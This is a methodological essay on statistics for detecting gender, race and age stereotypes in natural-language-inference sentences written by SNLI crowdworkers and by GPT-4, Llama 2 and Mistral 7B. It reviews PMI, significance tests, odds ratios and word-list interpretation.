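Both studies marked words that passed a *likelihood ratio test*, which measures how poorly the counts fit the assumption that the word and the gender term are unrelated. For "sewing" and "woman", the test uses four counts:

| | Actual | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" in caption, "sewing" in reply | 12 | 4 |
| no "woman", "sewing" in reply | 8 | 16 |
| "woman" in caption, no "sewing" | 7,988 | 7,996 |
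| no "woman", no "sewing" | 31,992 | 31,984 |

For each row, the program multiplies the actual count by the logarithm of the ratio of the actual count to the expected count. It then adds the four results and doubles the total, which gives 15.3 for "sewing". If the word and the term were unrelated, a value that high would occur about once in 11,000 tries, a p-value of 0.00009.

For "thimble", the value is 9.7 and the p-value is about 0.002. The test therefore gives stronger evidence for "sewing", which PMI ranked lower. PMI is the logarithm in the first row. The test multiplies that logarithm by the number of sentences used to calculate it, so a high ratio from three sentences counts for less than a lower ratio from twelve.

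The p-values come from an approximation that works poorly for very small counts. For "thimble", the exact probability of three out of three is 0.008, about four times the approximate value. An exact test, such as Fisher's, is safer when a word has only a few occurrences.

The test also doesn't distinguish unusually common words from unusually rare ones. This matters for short lists, where so few words reach the minimum count that some listed words may have a negative PMI. The test's formula is also printed incorrectly in the 2017 paper. According to Rudinger and May's notes on the code, the sums should be products, but the published results used the correct version.

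### Correcting for many tests

A test at the 1% level wrongly flags about one unrelated word in a hundred, or around ten out of 1,000 candidate words for each gender term. Many of these false alarms will be near the top of a ranked list, because the most extreme words come first.

Rudinger and colleagues dealt with this by using the *Holm-Bonferroni procedure*, which limits the chance of any false alarm across a set of tests. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest. With 1,000 tests at the 1% level, the lowest must be at most 0.01 / 1,000, the next at most 0.01 / 999, and so on until one fails. That word and all those after it count as not significant. "Sewing", at 0.00009, would miss the first threshold of 0.00001. They applied the procedure to all candidate word pairs, once for the whole corpus and once for each label.

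Proebsting and Poliak marked significance at the same two levels, 1% and 0.1%, but their paper doesn't mention a correction. If they made none, a mark in their lists is much weaker evidence than the same mark in the 2017 lists. Counting the marks in each study would not fairly compare models with crowdworkers.

Some high-ranking words have no mark. "Sewing", for example, is third in Mistral 7B's main list for "woman" but did not pass even the 1% test. Such words are worth checking in a larger sample, but they shouldn't be the main evidence for a stereotype.

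The Holm-Bonferroni procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it can discard many real associations. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is more lenient. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the words that pass. With a limit of 5%, a list of 40 significant words would contain about two false ones on average. That is acceptable for an exploratory list that a person will read, but Holm-Bonferroni is better when a single false claim would be a serious problem.

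Neither procedure corrects for sentences that aren't independent. Flickr30k has about five captions per photo, so five captions about the same woman at a sewing machine may all produce the same word. A list that pools all three labels also uses three replies to each caption. Both kinds of repetition will make the p-values too low. One remedy is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole photos rather than single sentences.

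### Comparing women and men directly

A word can have a high PMI with "woman" even if it is no more common in replies to captions about women than in replies to captions about men. Suppose "coworkers" occurs in 60 replies, 20 of them to captions about women and 40 to captions about men. It never occurs in replies to the other 16,000 captions, many of which describe dogs or landscapes. Its PMI is log 1.67, or 0.51, with both "woman" and "man", so it could appear in both lists. But the model used it at the same rate for both groups, in 0.25% of its replies.

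Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, proposed subtracting one PMI from the other. The overall frequency of the word cancels out, which leaves a simple ratio:

PMI(woman, *w*) − PMI(man, *w*) = log [ P(*w* given woman) / P(*w* given man) ]

The rate for "sewing" is 12 in 8,000 (0.15%) for women and 6 in 16,000 (0.0375%) for men, so the model is four times as likely to write the word after a caption about a woman as after one about a man. The logarithm of this ratio is 1.39, which equals 1.10 minus −0.29. Unlike a single PMI, the ratio doesn't depend on how many captions mention each gender.

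Valentini and colleagues also showed how to calculate the uncertainty. When a word is rare in both groups, the ratio is almost the same as the *odds ratio*, which divides the replies with the word by the replies without it in each group and then compares the results. For "sewing", the odds ratio is 4.005. Statisticians have a standard formula for its margin of error, and for rare words it reduces to the two counts that matter:

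standard error ≈ √(1/12 + 1/6) = 0.5

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.41 to 2.37 on the logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a ratio between about 1.5 and 10.7. The data suggest that "sewing" is more common for women, but not whether the difference is modest or very large. With four times as many replies and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 2.4 and 6.5.

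The shortcut fails for common words. If "playing" appears in 30% of replies about men and 20% of replies about women, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5 but the odds ratio is 1.7. For such words, the ratio of rates, with its own margin of error, is the better figure to report.

The evidence for a gender difference in "sewing" is weaker than the earlier test suggested. Comparing captions about women with captions about men gives a p-value of about 0.006, while comparing captions about women with all other captions gave 0.00009. Those other captions included 16,000 that mention neither women nor men, such as captions about dogs, and "sewing" rarely comes up for them.

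Valentini and colleagues tried their measure on English Wikipedia, counting words that occurred within ten words of each other. "Nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near female terms as near male ones. The scores for occupations had a correlation of 0.69 with the proportion of US workers in each who were women, close to the 0.71 for two more complicated measures. This suggests that simple counts can pick up real differences in how a text treats women and men, although Wikipedia is a far larger sample than any set of model replies.

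An interval is too optimistic if a researcher picks the word because it is at the top of a list. Chance tends to inflate the ratios of such words, so they usually shrink in new data. A simple solution is to choose the words using half the photos and calculate the intervals from the other half.

The same formula can compare two models. Suppose the ratio for "sewing" is 4 in one model and 2 in another, and the logarithm of each ratio has a standard error of 0.5. The logarithms differ by 0.69. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71, so this result doesn't establish that the first model's sentences are more stereotyped. Comparing models with SNLI workers requires the same check, which two ranked lists side by side don't provide.

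### Words that one group never gets

"Thimble" never occurs after "man", so its rate for men is zero and the ratio is infinite. The usual solution is *smoothing*, which means adding a small number to the counts. The choice of number matters a great deal when counts are low:

| Added to each count | Ratio for "thimble" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.7 to 271 |
| 0.01 | 602 | too wide to be useful |

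Both ratios are far above the 4 for "sewing", but their intervals show that they mean little. With 0.5, a common choice in statistics, the interval includes 1, so there may be no gender difference. Valentini and colleagues used 0.01 in a later study of Wikipedia. That is reasonable for 1.7 billion words from which they had removed any word occurring fewer than 100 times, but it would put the rarest words at the top of a list based on a few thousand sentences.

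A ranking should therefore never use smoothed ratios alone. One alternative is to sort words by the lower end of their intervals. "Sewing" then scores 1.5 and "thimble" 0.7, which puts them in a more sensible order.

### Bias scores in shuffled text

Many studies measure bias in text with *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. A typical score measures how much closer a word is to "she" than to "he". Embeddings are tempting for small datasets because they use indirect connections, so they can detect a pattern spread over many synonyms. PMI would miss that pattern unless a researcher grouped the synonyms by hand.

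Embedding scores can depend on how common a word is. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, randomly shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia. This kept each word's frequency but destroyed its context, so no word should have had any link with gender. Two popular kinds of embedding still gave frequent words a male score on average, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. One of them, GloVe, also gave rare words a female score.

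This is probably because "he" appears 11.8 million times in that text and "she" only 3.5 million times. The PMI difference did much better, showing no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly toward male at every frequency level. Its scores also varied more for rare words, as the "thimble" example suggests.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia. Once "he" was rare enough, GloVe scored "war" and "battle" as more female than "hostess". In *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024) criticize the significance tests used with such scores and show that data generated without the bias being measured can produce similar results.

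This is a good reason not to replace PMI with embeddings trained on the model's replies, especially if the captions mention men much more often than women. Studies that use embeddings may still be right, but no one can interpret a score without first comparing it with shuffled text.

PMI lists would benefit from the same check. A program can randomly reassign the replies to different captions within each label, remove from each reply any words that appear in its new caption, and build the lists again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how high the top words score when the captions have no influence on the replies. If the top words in the real list score no higher, the list's order is mostly due to chance.

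### Which statistic to use

The right choice depends on the question:

| Question | How to count | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Which words are worth reading for a gender term? | premise to hypothesis | PMI, with a minimum count and the number of sentences beside each word |
| How does a model describe the women it writes about? | same hypothesis | PMI, with the same precautions |
| Which associations are unlikely to be luck? | either | likelihood ratio test or an exact test, corrected for the number of words |
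| Does a model use a word more for women than for men? | premise to hypothesis, without captions that mention both | ratio of the two rates, with a confidence interval |
| Is the gap larger for one model than for another? | premise to hypothesis, same captions for both models | difference between the logarithms of the two ratios, with its own interval |

The last two comparisons still need matched premises to rule out caption bias, and matched premises need a test designed for pairs.

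## What the lists show for man, woman, boy, girl, male and female

Proebsting and Poliak printed word lists for eleven gender terms. The lists for "man", "men", "woman" and "women" contain most of the evidence for stereotypes. Many of the other lists contain little except synonyms and small grammatical words.

### Man, men, woman and women

The main lists pool all three labels and count words in the same written sentence as the gender term. Proebsting and Poliak recalculated the SNLI lists in the same way, so these lists can be compared between the crowdworkers and the models. Each list gives the ten words with the highest PMI, in order. A dagger marks words that passed the significance test at the 1% level or stricter.

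| Term | Writer | Top ten words |
|---|---|---|
| woman | SNLI | mascara†, knits†, applies†, sleds, lipstick, makeup†, secret, knitting†, scarf, countryside |
| | GPT-4 | ballgown, gala, bikini†, oven†, dress†, ballroom†, cookies†, baking†, heels†, button |
| | Llama 2 | lap†, makeup†, applying†, arms†, nails†, mirror†, sink, knitting†, sunbathing†, flower† |
| | Mistral 7B | cradling†, arms, sewing, baby†, flower†, newborn, serving, gymnastics, herself, her† |
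| man | SNLI | burns, surfs, nose, buys, container, internet, orders, tractor, popcorn, dives |
| | GPT-4 | spiderman, shaving†, suit†, mowing†, hamburger, tuxedo, beard†, tie†, proposing, frowning† |
| | Llama 2 | shaving†, basketball†, beard†, guitar†, girlfriend, three, golf†, stadium†, walks†, ironing |
| | Mistral 7B | diving†, thrown, net, western, tame, horse, wild, his†, cutting, swinging† |
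| women | SNLI | cakes†, yoga, praying, volleyball, dresses, thinking, fruit, tea, talking†, dance |
| | GPT-4 | dresses†, mall†, yoga†, tea, shopping†, relaxing†, picnic†, sunbathing†, baking, dancing† |
| | Llama 2 | tea†, clothing†, socializing, smiling, each, other, routine, party, standing, dancing |
| | Mistral 7B | japanese†, traditional†, clothes, talking, groceries, posing, conversation, shopping, smiling, relaxing |
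| men | SNLI | burn, compete†, wrestling, suits†, poker, celebrate, passing, uniforms, chess, cars |
| | GPT-4 | suits†, hats, laying, installing, football†, hard, basketball†, gym†, rodeo, skyscraper† |
| | Llama 2 | football†, dark, field†, basketball†, instruments, games†, video†, inside, room, playing† |
| | Mistral 7B | boxing†, suits†, robes, ring, sparring†, fighting†, court, football, basketball†, match |

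Proebsting and Poliak found that both crowdworkers and models associated men with work, physical activity and violence. Both associated women with leisure and physical appearance, and the models also associated women with domestic tasks.

The table seems to show some stereotypes. "Basketball" has a dagger with "man" or "men" in every model, and "baking", "cradling" and "shopping" are all associated with women. But some of the contrast comes from how Proebsting and Poliak label the groups. They count basketball and golf as physical activity for men, and dancing and yoga as leisure for women, although all four are both physical activity and leisure. They also count "knits" as leisure when crowdworkers wrote it, but "knitting" as domestic when models did.

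They also list "arms" and "lap" under women's appearance. Mistral 7B's list has "arms" right after "cradling" and also includes "baby" and "newborn", so most of those sentences are probably about holding a child, which is a stereotype about childcare rather than appearance.

The ten words in a list are rarely separate pieces of evidence, because a model that repeats itself can fill half the list with one idea. For example, "Western", "tame", "horse" and "wild" look like parts of one phrase about a man taming a wild horse. "Japanese", "traditional" and "clothes" also look like a single phrase.

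Repetition may also explain why the models' lists have more daggers. Out of 40 words in each list, GPT-4 has 26 with daggers, Llama 2 has 24, Mistral 7B has 14 and SNLI has 9. A phrase that one model uses dozens of times passes the test easily, so the daggers don't show that GPT-4 is more stereotyped than people are.

The lists show that the human baseline for men is weak. None of the ten SNLI words for "man" has a dagger. Only two of the nine SNLI words that Proebsting and Poliak cite as evidence of male stereotypes, "compete" and "suits", passed the test.

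Only nine of the 120 model entries in the table, such as "makeup" for "woman" and "suits" for "men", also appear in the crowdworkers' SNLI list for the same term. The models and crowdworkers mostly share themes rather than exact words, so how similar they seem depends on how a reader groups the words.

### The same terms, label by label

The lists for separate labels use premise-to-hypothesis counting, so the gender term comes from the caption. These are the models' top five words:

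| Term and label | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, entailment | bathroom, firearm, casual, embracing, machine | entertaining, his†, paper, wood, father† | presentation, romantic, moment, a†, scaling |
| man, neutral | latte, cigar, warehouse, guy†, adventurer | article, summit, fan, avoid, seafood | conference, debris, board, summit, a† |
| man, contradiction | café, bikini, hat, dolphins, formal | waters, packed, negotiating, kidnapping, before | shirt, costume, tie, a†, individual† |
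| men, entailment | workers, construction†, machinery, project, site | parade†, marching†, industrial, formal, construction† | fishermen†, workers†, job†, military†, personnel |
| men, neutral | guys†, foundation, industrial, soldiers†, workers† | cowboys†, soldiers†, complex†, fishermen, workers† | workers†, soldiers†, cowboys, long-distance, vendors |
| men, contradiction | individuals†, playground†, women†, people†, everyone† | awards†, ballet, celebrities†, players†, parade | casual, admiring, dressed†, they†, already |
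| woman, entailment | female†, stand, exiting, lady†, toys | scientist, mother†, her, customer, off | exiting, scientist, her†, speaking, a† |
| woman, neutral | quilt†, businesswoman, bag, lady†, casual | savoring, meditating, furry, considering, hiker | lady, else, beauty, her†, hands |
| woman, contradiction | lady†, suit†, man†, a†, dinner | perched, premiere, bicycle, singing, world | makeup, accessories, getting, her, shopping |
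| women, entailment | ladies†, females†, lady†, conversation, walking | costumes, gathering, sporting, dancing, socializing | athletes, people†, clothing, street, outdoors |
| women, neutral | ladies†, fruits, vegetables, female†, restaurant | ladies, shopping, choreographed, store, local | females†, female†, woman†, singing, show |
| women, contradiction | suits†, ladies†, men†, meeting, business | men†, football, celebrities†, during, competing | people†, clothing, being, any, performers |

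The clearest pattern is that all three models add manual or military work to captions about "men", usually in words marked with a dagger. The lists for "man" show no comparable pattern. They include a firearm and a cigar, but also a latte, and the only words marked with a dagger are pronouns, articles, "father" and general words such as "guy".

The female stereotypes are much weaker here than in the main lists. Under entailment and neutral, "quilt" and "mother" are the only words marked with daggers that aren't grammatical words or other names for women or people. "Mother" is weaker evidence of a stereotype than it appears, because Llama 2 also links "father" to "man". The model seems to describe adults with children as parents, whatever the adults' gender.

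Part of the drop may be due to less data, since each of these lists uses a single label. But this way of counting also gives better evidence of elicitation bias. Citing only the main lists will overstate what the study found about women.

Proebsting and Poliak point out several exceptions. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B associate "woman" with "scientist", and GPT-4 associates it with "businesswoman". Llama 2's list for "women" includes "sporting", and Mistral 7B's includes "athletes".

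None of these exceptions has a dagger. The models were also given the same captions, so a few photos of women in laboratories could put "scientist" on both lists. "Exiting" also appears for "woman" in two models, presumably for a similar reason. "Businesswoman" is doubtful because it applies only to women, so three uses could put it near the top even if the model produced "businessman" far more often for men.

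The contradiction lists are harder to interpret because a writer can contradict a caption by changing the person's gender. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that "suits", "meeting" and "business" in contradictions of captions about women may show a gender bias, but the words may equally describe men whom the model substituted for the women.

### Boy, girl, male and female

The lists for these terms are much less informative. For entailment, the models' top words were:

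| Term | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | active, his, playground, male, trick | child†, a†, urban, enjoying, playing | a†, young†, group, child†, standing |
| boys | children†, sport, event, activity, participating | children†, physical, activity†, engaging†, outdoors | children†, event, sport, outdoors, playing |
| girl | female†, a†, riding, musical, instrument | a†, wearing, place, public, the | wearing, a†, young, physical, activity |
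| girls | females†, children†, game, sport, participating | students, athletes, indoors, activity, physical | sports, celebrating, people†, are†, there† |
| male | man†, at, performing, a, two | their, a, outdoors, on, is | man, performing, space, riding, a |
| female | woman†, athlete, the, playing, performing | a, playing, person, is | woman†, performing, an, playing, is |

A few words in this table could be read as stereotypes, though none of them has a dagger. Llama 2 puts boys "outdoors" and girls "indoors", and GPT-4 associates the boy with a playground and the girl with a musical instrument. Sport appears for both boys and girls. Most of the other words are generalizations such as "children" and "activity", which the prompt encourages by asking for something definitely true.

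The neutral lists, where the models had more freedom, are hardly more revealing:

| Term | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | hide, seek, kid†, teenager, swimming | young†, summer, person, a†, kid | child†, how, young†, practicing, swimming |
| boys | kids†, game, their, playing, group | sport, kids†, team, participating, game | children†, sport, running, kids†, fun |
| girl | woman†, young†, teenager, lady†, child | instrument, expressing, woman†, young†, favorite | woman†, young†, subject, little, her |
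| girls | match, group, team, a†, practicing | teenagers†, teammates, women†, friendly, sisters | females†, female, children†, athletes, could† |
| male | man†, a†, park, at, on | man†, practicing, break, couple, on | man†, a†, performing, his, couple |
| female | woman†, practicing, lady, her, a | woman†, a, of, is | exercise, woman, a, be, for |

The lists for "girl" and "boy" differ in a way that Proebsting and Poliak don't discuss. After captions about a girl, all three models use "woman" and "young", both with daggers. After captions about a boy, they use "kid", "child" or "young", but "man" isn't on any of the lists. This is probably because English speakers often call adult women girls and rarely call adult men boys, so "a young woman" is a sensible rewording of many captions about a girl. If so, the models learned the difference from the people who wrote the captions.

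For contradiction, the lists were:

| Term | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | kid, his†, girl†, classroom, quietly | surfing, teenager, suit, tie, working | a†, man, subject†, reading, is |
| boys | are†, beach, a, swimming, the | players, competing, team, game, astronauts | kids†, photo, inside, individuals, in |
| girl | boy†, video, a†, his, climbing | ice, child†, professional, mountain, toy | a†, any, wearing, subject, book |
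| girls | boys†, field, studying, football, soccer | celebrities†, premiere, cats, movie, show | children, individuals†, a, park, are |
| male | skiing, a, mountain, woman, cooking | sunny, preparing, man, an, park | subject, a, wearing, bench, sitting |
| female | skiing, basketball, mountain, man, a | fashion, man, playing, a, is | a, subject, playing, person, is |

GPT-4's list for "male" contains "woman" and "cooking", and its list for "female" contains "man" and "basketball". Those pairs look stereotyped, but they have no daggers, and both lists also contain "skiing" and "mountain".

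The three tables contain 54 lists. Apart from grammatical words, "young" and words for people, only "activity", "engaging" and "subject" have daggers. None of these three words is a stereotype on its own. The lists don't show whether the models stereotype boys and girls.

### Why "a" and "is" reach the top

A word such as "is" appears in most sentences regardless of topic, so its PMI with any gender term should be close to zero. In a list drawn from a lot of text, hundreds of more distinctive words would rank above it. It can reach the top five only if almost no other words met the minimum of three occurrences.

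The lengths of the lists support this. Each should have five words, but ten of the twelve lists for "he", including those for SNLI, have fewer. The study includes no lists for "she".

The shortage of data is an inference, because Proebsting and Poliak don't report the number of sentences behind each list. Suppose that "female" occurs in 20 of the 2,175 captions in the evaluation set. A word would then have to appear in 3 of the 20 replies for a given label, or 15%. Words like "a" and "playing" can be that common, but "ballerina" can't. If "female" were equally common in the 44,543 training captions, there would be about 410 replies for each label, and a word would need to appear in fewer than 1% of them.

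SNLI itself provides a better check. Rudinger and colleagues used the whole corpus and a stricter minimum of five, yet their lists have far more content. These are the first five words of each 2017 list and everything in the corresponding 2025 list:

| Term and label | 2017 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| boys, entailment | males, children, boy, kids, four | playing, are, the |
| boys, neutral | skip, sons, brothers, twins, muddy | their, and, of, are, a |
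| boys, contradiction | girls, sisters, sons, bunk, homework | girls, playing, are, the |
| girls, entailment | cheerleaders, females, girl, dancers, children | girl, some, their, wearing, are |
| girls, neutral | fifteen, slumber, gymnasts, cheerleading, bikinis | girl, some, they, at, are |
| girls, contradiction | sking, boys, 50, brothers, sisters | boys, their, two, playing, a |

The crowdworkers' sentences hadn't changed, so the cheerleaders and slumber parties must have disappeared from the 2025 lists because those lists used less of the corpus. Stereotypes in the models' sentences could be missing from the lists for the same reason. Recounting the existing training sets would probably show whether they are, without running the models again.

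### Race and age

The race and ethnicity lists are even emptier. Six of the nine model lists for "caucasian" contain only the word "is". Proebsting and Poliak describe the racial associations as unclear and say that the gender stereotypes seem stronger. They suggest this may be because the models' sentences mention race much less often than the crowdworkers' sentences do. They compared how often each set mentions race by counting race words followed by a word for a person, such as "asian woman".

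That explanation doesn't fit these lists very well. The lists start from race words in the captions, and every writer got the same captions. SNLI's lists for "african" are as empty as the models' lists, although its crowdworkers mentioned race more often. A shortage of captions containing these words explains why both sets of lists are empty.

"Asian" is common enough to produce fuller lists, which deserve more attention than the study gives them. GPT-4's lists include "cooking", "food", "sushi" and "lunch", and Llama 2's include "food" and "restaurant". Llama 2 also lists "dining" for "asians", with a dagger. Rudinger and colleagues found a similar cluster of food words in 2017. GPT-4 and Mistral 7B both list "tourists" for "asian", with a dagger for Mistral 7B, which may reflect a habit of treating Asian people as visitors. Photos of street markets and restaurants could produce many of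 the same words, so a firm conclusion would need matched premises.

The rarity of race words does show in the contradiction lists. SNLI's list for "asian" includes "american", "white" and "black", because crowdworkers often replaced one group with another. None of the models' lists for "asian" contains another ethnic group. Training to avoid sensitive topics might be the reason, but the study doesn't test that.

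The age lists have more words, but most are synonyms or opposites. Entailments for "elderly" and "old" contain "senior" and "older", and contradictions contain "young" and "children". The neutral lists also contain family roles. After captions with "old", GPT-4 writes "grandson" and "grandmother", Mistral 7B writes "grandmother", and Llama 2 writes "grandfather". An old woman in a photo need not be anyone's grandmother, so this is a guess about family based on age. Crowdworkers made the same guess in the 2017 lists, which have "grandmother" for "old woman" and "grandpa" for "old man".

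### Sorting the words before interpreting them

Someone who looks at a list headed "woman" will notice "quilt" and skip over "exiting". Putting every word into a category makes it harder to ignore the dull ones. Six categories cover most cases:

| Category | What belongs there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | another name for the same people, including general ones | "lady" for "woman", "kid" for "boy" |
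| True by definition | something the gender term already implies | "female" for "woman", "young" for "girl" |
| Function word | articles, pronouns and other grammatical words | "a", "is", "her" |
| Stereotype | something people commonly associate with this gender | "soldiers" for "men", "quilt" for "woman" |
| Counter-stereotype | something people commonly associate with the other gender | "scientist" for "woman", "ironing" for "man" |
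| Unclear | anything else | "button", "exiting", "summit" |

The sorting works best if the reader doesn't know which gender term, label or writer a word came from, so someone else can shuffle the words from all the lists together. The reader removes the function words, then marks each remaining word as commonly associated with women, with men or with neither. The other person then reveals the gender terms. A word marked "women" counts as a stereotype if it came from a list for "woman" and a counter-stereotype if it came from a list for "man". The reader also identifies synonyms at this step, because a word such as "lady" is a synonym only in a list for women.

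Some words fit two categories. "Beard" and "shaving" are almost part of the definition of "man", and "fishermen" combines a gendered word with a guess about someone's job. It helps to write down a rule for such cases before starting.

The counts below show how many words from the models' entailment and neutral lists for the four main terms fall into each category. Each row covers 30 words. The gender terms were visible while the words were being sorted, so the counts are an illustration rather than a blind test. Jobs count as stereotypes or counter-stereotypes even when the word is gendered, and "mother" and "father" count as unclear.

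| Term | Synonym | True by definition | Function word | Stereotype | Counter-stereotype | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| men | 1 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| woman | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| women | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 12 |

More than half of the stereotypes come from "men", and almost half of all the words are unclear. "Woman" has slightly more counter-stereotypes than stereotypes, which is surprising given the main lists. The contradiction lists need to be sorted separately, with the full sentences at hand, because a sentence may change the gender of the person in the caption.

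In *Talking about other people*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018) used the same photo captions, from Flickr30k, and sorted 3,401 descriptions of people by hand into 20 categories, such as age, clothing, mood and occupation. About 10% of the descriptions didn't fully fit. They warned that someone else might not come up with similar categories, and they published their data so that others could check. A gender study should publish its sorted words for the same reason.

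### Are neutral sentences again the most stereotyped?

In 2017, Rudinger and colleagues thought the neutral lists looked the most stereotyped. The models' lists don't clearly show the same pattern. In the sort above, 15 of the 60 entailment words and 17 of the 60 neutral words are stereotypes. The daggers are also spread almost evenly across the labels, with 20 under entailment, 19 under neutral and 22 under contradiction.

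The recalculated SNLI lists fit the 2017 judgment better. By the same rules, only "gun" and "workers" are stereotypes among the 20 entailment words. The neutral lists have seven: "cowboy", "businessmen", "workers", "construction", "husband", "dress" and "clothes". With so few words, that difference could easily be due to chance.

If the difference between people and models is real, it may be because models add more guesses to sentences that should be definitely true. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B did this often in the label check. But GPT-4, which made far fewer such errors, has almost as many stereotypes under entailment (six) as under neutral (seven). Many of its entailment words, such as "construction" and "machinery", may simply follow from captions about building sites.

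### How much readers disagree

All these counts depend on someone deciding what a stereotype is. Sotnikova, Cao and colleagues (2021), including Rudinger, measured how well people agree on that in *Analyzing Stereotypes in Generative Text Inference Tasks*. To write hypotheses, they trained one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on SNLI and another on MNLI. They also used COMET, a model built for common-sense inferences.

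The premises described ordinary situations and named a group, as in "A Cuban person needs help". Sotnikova and colleagues had the two GPT-2 models generate only neutral hypotheses, because contradictions tended to state the opposite of the premise. The four authors then judged 1,281 of these hypotheses, including 255 that all four rated.

Three raters gave the same answer 91.8% of the time on whether a sentence was grammatical and added information, and 85.8% of the time on whether it was plausible. They agreed only 21.8% of the time on whether it contained a stereotype.

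Sotnikova and colleagues also report that two raters picked at random agreed about stereotypes 61.2% of the time, while all four never agreed. These figures can't both come from the same set of answers. Four raters form six pairs, and at most three of those pairs can match unless all four raters agree, so pairs could agree at most half the time. The researchers may have used different sentences for the two figures, or treated "maybe" differently.

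Even 61.2% would be close to the agreement expected by chance. The raters found stereotypes in about 28% of the sentences, counting "maybe" as "yes". Two people who each marked 28% of the sentences at random would agree on about 60% of all sentences (0.28² + 0.72²).

Some of the disagreements arose because raters recognized different stereotypes. When a model continued the sentence about the Cuban person with the person getting a job, one rater saw a stereotype about Cubans having trouble finding work, and another saw no stereotype. In another continuation, a Latin American person with a child "then gets pregnant", and some raters recognized a stereotype about Latin American birth rates that others had never heard of. The raters were a Russian woman, a Chinese woman, and a white American man and woman, all with advanced degrees, so a broader group might disagree even more.

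Gender stereotypes may be easier to recognize than many of these, because most people know them. But the raters found stereotypes in fewer than 10% of the plausible sentences about a "woman", which seems to conflict with the word lists. The results can differ because raters who judge one sentence at a time can miss a pattern that appears only across thousands of them. Insulting sentences that are rare can also be missed when words are counted.

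At least three people with different backgrounds should sort the words in the lists independently and publish their separate counts. If one person finds 18 stereotypes for "men" and another finds 10, the report should give both numbers. Averaging them or arguing until everyone agrees would hide how much the result depends on who sorted the words.

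## Words that come from the instructions to write something true, possible or false

Instructions to write something true, possible or false lead a model to use certain kinds of words, whether the caption mentions a woman, a man or a dog. Such a word can reach a gender list without reflecting any view of women or men.

### A vocabulary for each label

Entailments tend to use general words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives an example in which "A dog runs in a field" becomes "An animal is outside". Neutral sentences often add an intention, because a caption rarely confirms one or rules it out. For a caption about a guy doing tricks on a dirt bike, the neutral sentence is "The man is practicing for BMX", although he may just be having fun. Some contradictions simply deny the caption. The phrase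 "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training set, always in a contradiction.

Proebsting and Poliak looked for *give-away words*, which strongly predict a sentence's label. A word qualified if at least 80% of the sentences containing it had the same label. These are some of the most frequent, with their counts. The SNLI row covers only the captions that the models also received.

| Writer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
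|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Humans (128), activity (47), interacting (34) | tall (418), first (298), birthday (227) | sleeping (1,747), Nobody (592), couch (477) |
| GPT-4 | person (11,764), outdoors (8,182), gathered (1,248) | to (7,087), friends (3,439), enjoying (2,073) | swimming (16,281), pool (14,638), reading (3,492) |
| Llama 2 | person (22,264), outdoors (2,390), engaging (1,689) | Someone (4,092), trying (3,023), practicing (1,142) | celebrity (2,359), cat (1,973), fashion (1,766) |
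| Mistral 7B | There (16,707), outdoors (1,055), urban (318) | be (5,154), may (3,815), friends (1,499) | sitting (14,564), bench (8,545), not (8,068) |

The models follow much the same strategies as the crowdworkers but repeat themselves far more. Roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions contain "swimming", usually in the phrase "swimming in a pool", which it wrote more than 10,000 times. Proebsting and Poliak report that Mistral 7B also wrote "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times, which can't be right if "bench" occurs only 8,545 times in its sentences, but the phrase is clearly very common.

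Mistral 7B also differs from the other models in that it often writes the uncertainty into the sentence, using "may" or "could", instead of describing something that might be true.

One of GPT-4's give-away words, "his", is gendered. It occurs 5,042 times, and 82% of the sentences containing it are neutral. This may be because descriptions of purposes and relationships often need a possessive, as in "waiting for his friends". "Her" isn't among GPT-4's ten most frequent neutral give-aways, perhaps only because fewer captions mention women.

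### Guessing the label without the caption

Whether "People are outdoors" is true depends on the photo, so nobody should be able to label that sentence without its caption. A *hypothesis-only classifier* is a program that learns from labeled hypotheses, without their premises, and then guesses the labels of new ones. With three equally common labels, random guessing is right about 33% of the time.

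Proebsting and Poliak trained classifiers of this kind using BERT, a small language model from Google. They trained one on each writer's sentences and tested it on all four sets. Their 2024 version gives the accuracies, shown here as percentages:

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral 7B | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
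| Mistral 7B | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

When trained and tested on sentences from the same writer, the classifier scored 86% to 96% for the models and 72% for the crowdworkers. Surprisingly, the classifier trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's sentences than on SNLI's. GPT-4's sentences seem to contain many of the same cues as the crowdworkers' sentences, but more consistently.

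Proebsting and Poliak also used Naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from individual words and ignores their order. Given only the ten most informative words, it labeled more than 60% of each model's sentences correctly, but on SNLI it did barely better than guessing.

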